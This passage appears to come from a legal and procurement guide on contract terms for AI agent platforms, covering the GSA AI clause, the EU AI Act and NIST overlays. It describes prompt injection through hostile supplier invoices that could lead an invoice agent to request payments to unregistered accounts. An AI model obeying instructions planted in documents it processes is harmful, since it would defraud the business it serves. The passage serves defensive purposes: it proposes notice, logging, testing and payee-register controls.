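The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 to tell agencies how to buy AI. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) connects the memorandum's policy against dependence on one vendor with the clause's rules on moving data to another supplier. The memorandum directs agencies, so it affects a vendor only through what an agency puts in a contract.

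Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. An injection fits that description, although the article doesn't name it. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would probably fall in the first group. An agent that only processes suppliers' invoices probably falls in neither, so its buyer can't rely on Article 15 even after those dates.

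NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST's proposal includes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. A buyer can use controls from a draft overlay, but should quote them in full in the contract, since the draft may change.

### Contract terms

An acceptance test covers one configuration, which the vendor may change afterwards. The contract therefore has to require the vendor to keep the tested configuration and set out what happens if it changes or fails. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance from agencies in several countries, recommends putting security requirements and the division of responsibility into the contract. The next table compares the GSA clause, as Legal 500, FedScoop and MeriTalk describe it, with terms for the invoice agent.

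| Matter | What the GSA clause gives the government | What the company should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| New or replaced model | 30 days' written notice in advance | The same, with the old model available until the company has retested |
| Model retired by its developer | Notice within 5 business days of the developer's own notice | The same, with no automatic switch to the successor |
| Weaker safeguards | Notice within 7 days | Notice in advance, except for urgent security fixes |
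| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours, daily updates, and records kept for 90 days | First notice within 24 hours; the rest unchanged |
| Logs | A summary of recorded steps and an audit trail, both available to other software | Every call, including refused ones, with its arguments, labels and deciding rule |
| Testing | The right to run automated assessments | The right to repeat the acceptance test after any listed change |
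| Suspension | At any time | At any time, with no fees while a promised control isn't working |
| Liability | After termination for cause, decommissioning costs up to 25% of the affected order | Losses from a failed control, up to the worst reachable outcome |

**Changes.** The clause gives the government a month's warning of a new model, but it lets a vendor report a weakened safeguard up to a week after the change. If the company can get advance notice of only one, it should choose weakened safeguards, because a lower filter threshold or a broader default permission can matter more for injection than a new model. The contract should therefore list what counts as a change. NCSC-NZ and the other agencies recommend that customers obtain an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of a system's AI components. The company can attach this inventory to the contract, add the system prompt, parser,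 tool descriptions, policy rules and filter thresholds, and require notice of a change to any item.

**Default settings.** The same attachment should record each security setting as the company tested it, who may change it, and what the platform does when a check fails or times out. The vendor shouldn't be able to reset these settings in an update. New tools and connectors should be off by default.

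**Incidents.** The GSA clause defines a reportable incident by its possible effect on government data. A hijacked invoice agent could request a bad payment without exposing any data, so the company's definition should include any tool call that resulted from an injection, even if software blocked it before it reached the payment system. Routine refusals can go into a weekly summary. Payments that go through need to be reported by telephone, because an attacker could get through three daily payment runs in 72 hours.

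The contract also has to say when the reporting period begins. If it begins when the vendor discovers a fault, and the model's developer finds the fault but takes ten days to tell the vendor, those ten days don't count towards the deadline. Legal 500 advises contractors to put reporting duties into their own supplier agreements for this reason. The company should ask whether its vendor has done so, and whether the vendor would tell it about an attack that succeeded against another customer through the same control.

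According to Mondaq, the GSA clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of the system's outputs. Under a private contract with similar wording, the company would own its data but not the records it needs to investigate an attack. It needs a separate right to export those records. A year would be a sensible minimum for that right, because a fraud may go unnoticed until a supplier chases an unpaid bill.

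**Liability.** No honest vendor can promise that injections will never succeed, and a company that insists on this will get either a refusal or a worthless promise. It should ask for a promise about ordinary software instead, such as:

> When configured as in Schedule A, the platform will refuse every payment call whose account number differs from the one in the supplier register, whatever text the model has read.

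A lawyer has to fit the wording to the rest of the contract, but anyone can test whether the promise holds. It also helps to agree in the contract who pays for a loss. The vendor pays if the platform lets through a payment to an unregistered account, the integrator pays if it connected the payment tool by a route that avoids the check, and the company pays if its own administrator switched the check off.

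The amount the vendor would have to pay matters as much as whether it accepts liability. If its standard terms cap liability at one year's fees, and those fees are £30,000, a £100,000 loss would leave the company £70,000 short even if the vendor accepted liability. The company can negotiate a higher cap for failures of the promised controls, lower the agent's daily payment limit to £30,000, or ask its insurer in writing whether its crime policy covers payments prepared by an agent.

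### Vendors' objections and the small buyer

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. A platform with thousands of customers can't keep an old model running for each of them, especially if it rents the model from another company. The platform may have to fix a dangerous fault within hours, so it can't always give a month's notice. A customer's attack tests could also disrupt the service for others.

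Most of these objections can be met without giving up the protection. The vendor can let the customer switch off payments until it has tested the new model, instead of keeping the old one for ever. Urgent fixes can take effect at once, with notice the same day. Test attacks can be run on an isolated copy to keep them away from other customers.

BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government standards. The request is reasonable, because a vendor can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. But if the company reveals every hostile invoice in advance, the vendor can train a filter to recognise them. The contract can describe the method, the number of attempts and what counts as failure, while the company keeps the wording of the attacks secret until the test is over.

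Responsibility for suppliers is harder to settle. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as FedScoop reported, and GSA narrowed its clause so that duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. That approach works for confidentiality but less well for injection, because a supplier's parser or policy engine can determine whether an attack succeeds even if the supplier never stores customer data. The buyer's direct vendor should stay responsible for the whole product, as the prime contractor does under the GSA clause.

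GSA also relaxed terms after industry comments. Mondaq reports that the final version narrowed incident reporting and replaced detailed duties on political neutrality with "reasonable efforts" at accuracy. The clause still overrides the vendor's commercial terms. A company with 80 employees cannot impose such a condition, and may have to accept the vendor's standard terms online or choose another vendor.

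Such a company should use its limited bargaining power on a few requests: notice of changes, log export and the right to suspend. These cost the vendor little, and a vendor that sells to the US government may already provide versions of them under the GSA clause. The company can ask for the same terms, or buy through an integrator that has negotiated them. It should avoid a long commitment, because being able to leave after a month is worth more than a liability clause it can't afford to enforce.

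A small buyer can also place the most important control in a system the vendor doesn't run. If the buyer's own payment system or bank refuses any payee that finance staff haven't registered, that check still works when the vendor changes the model, resets a default or misses an incident. The agent's credential must not allow it to change the list of payees. The buyer can then accept weaker contract terms for the agent, because the vendor no longer controls where the money can go.
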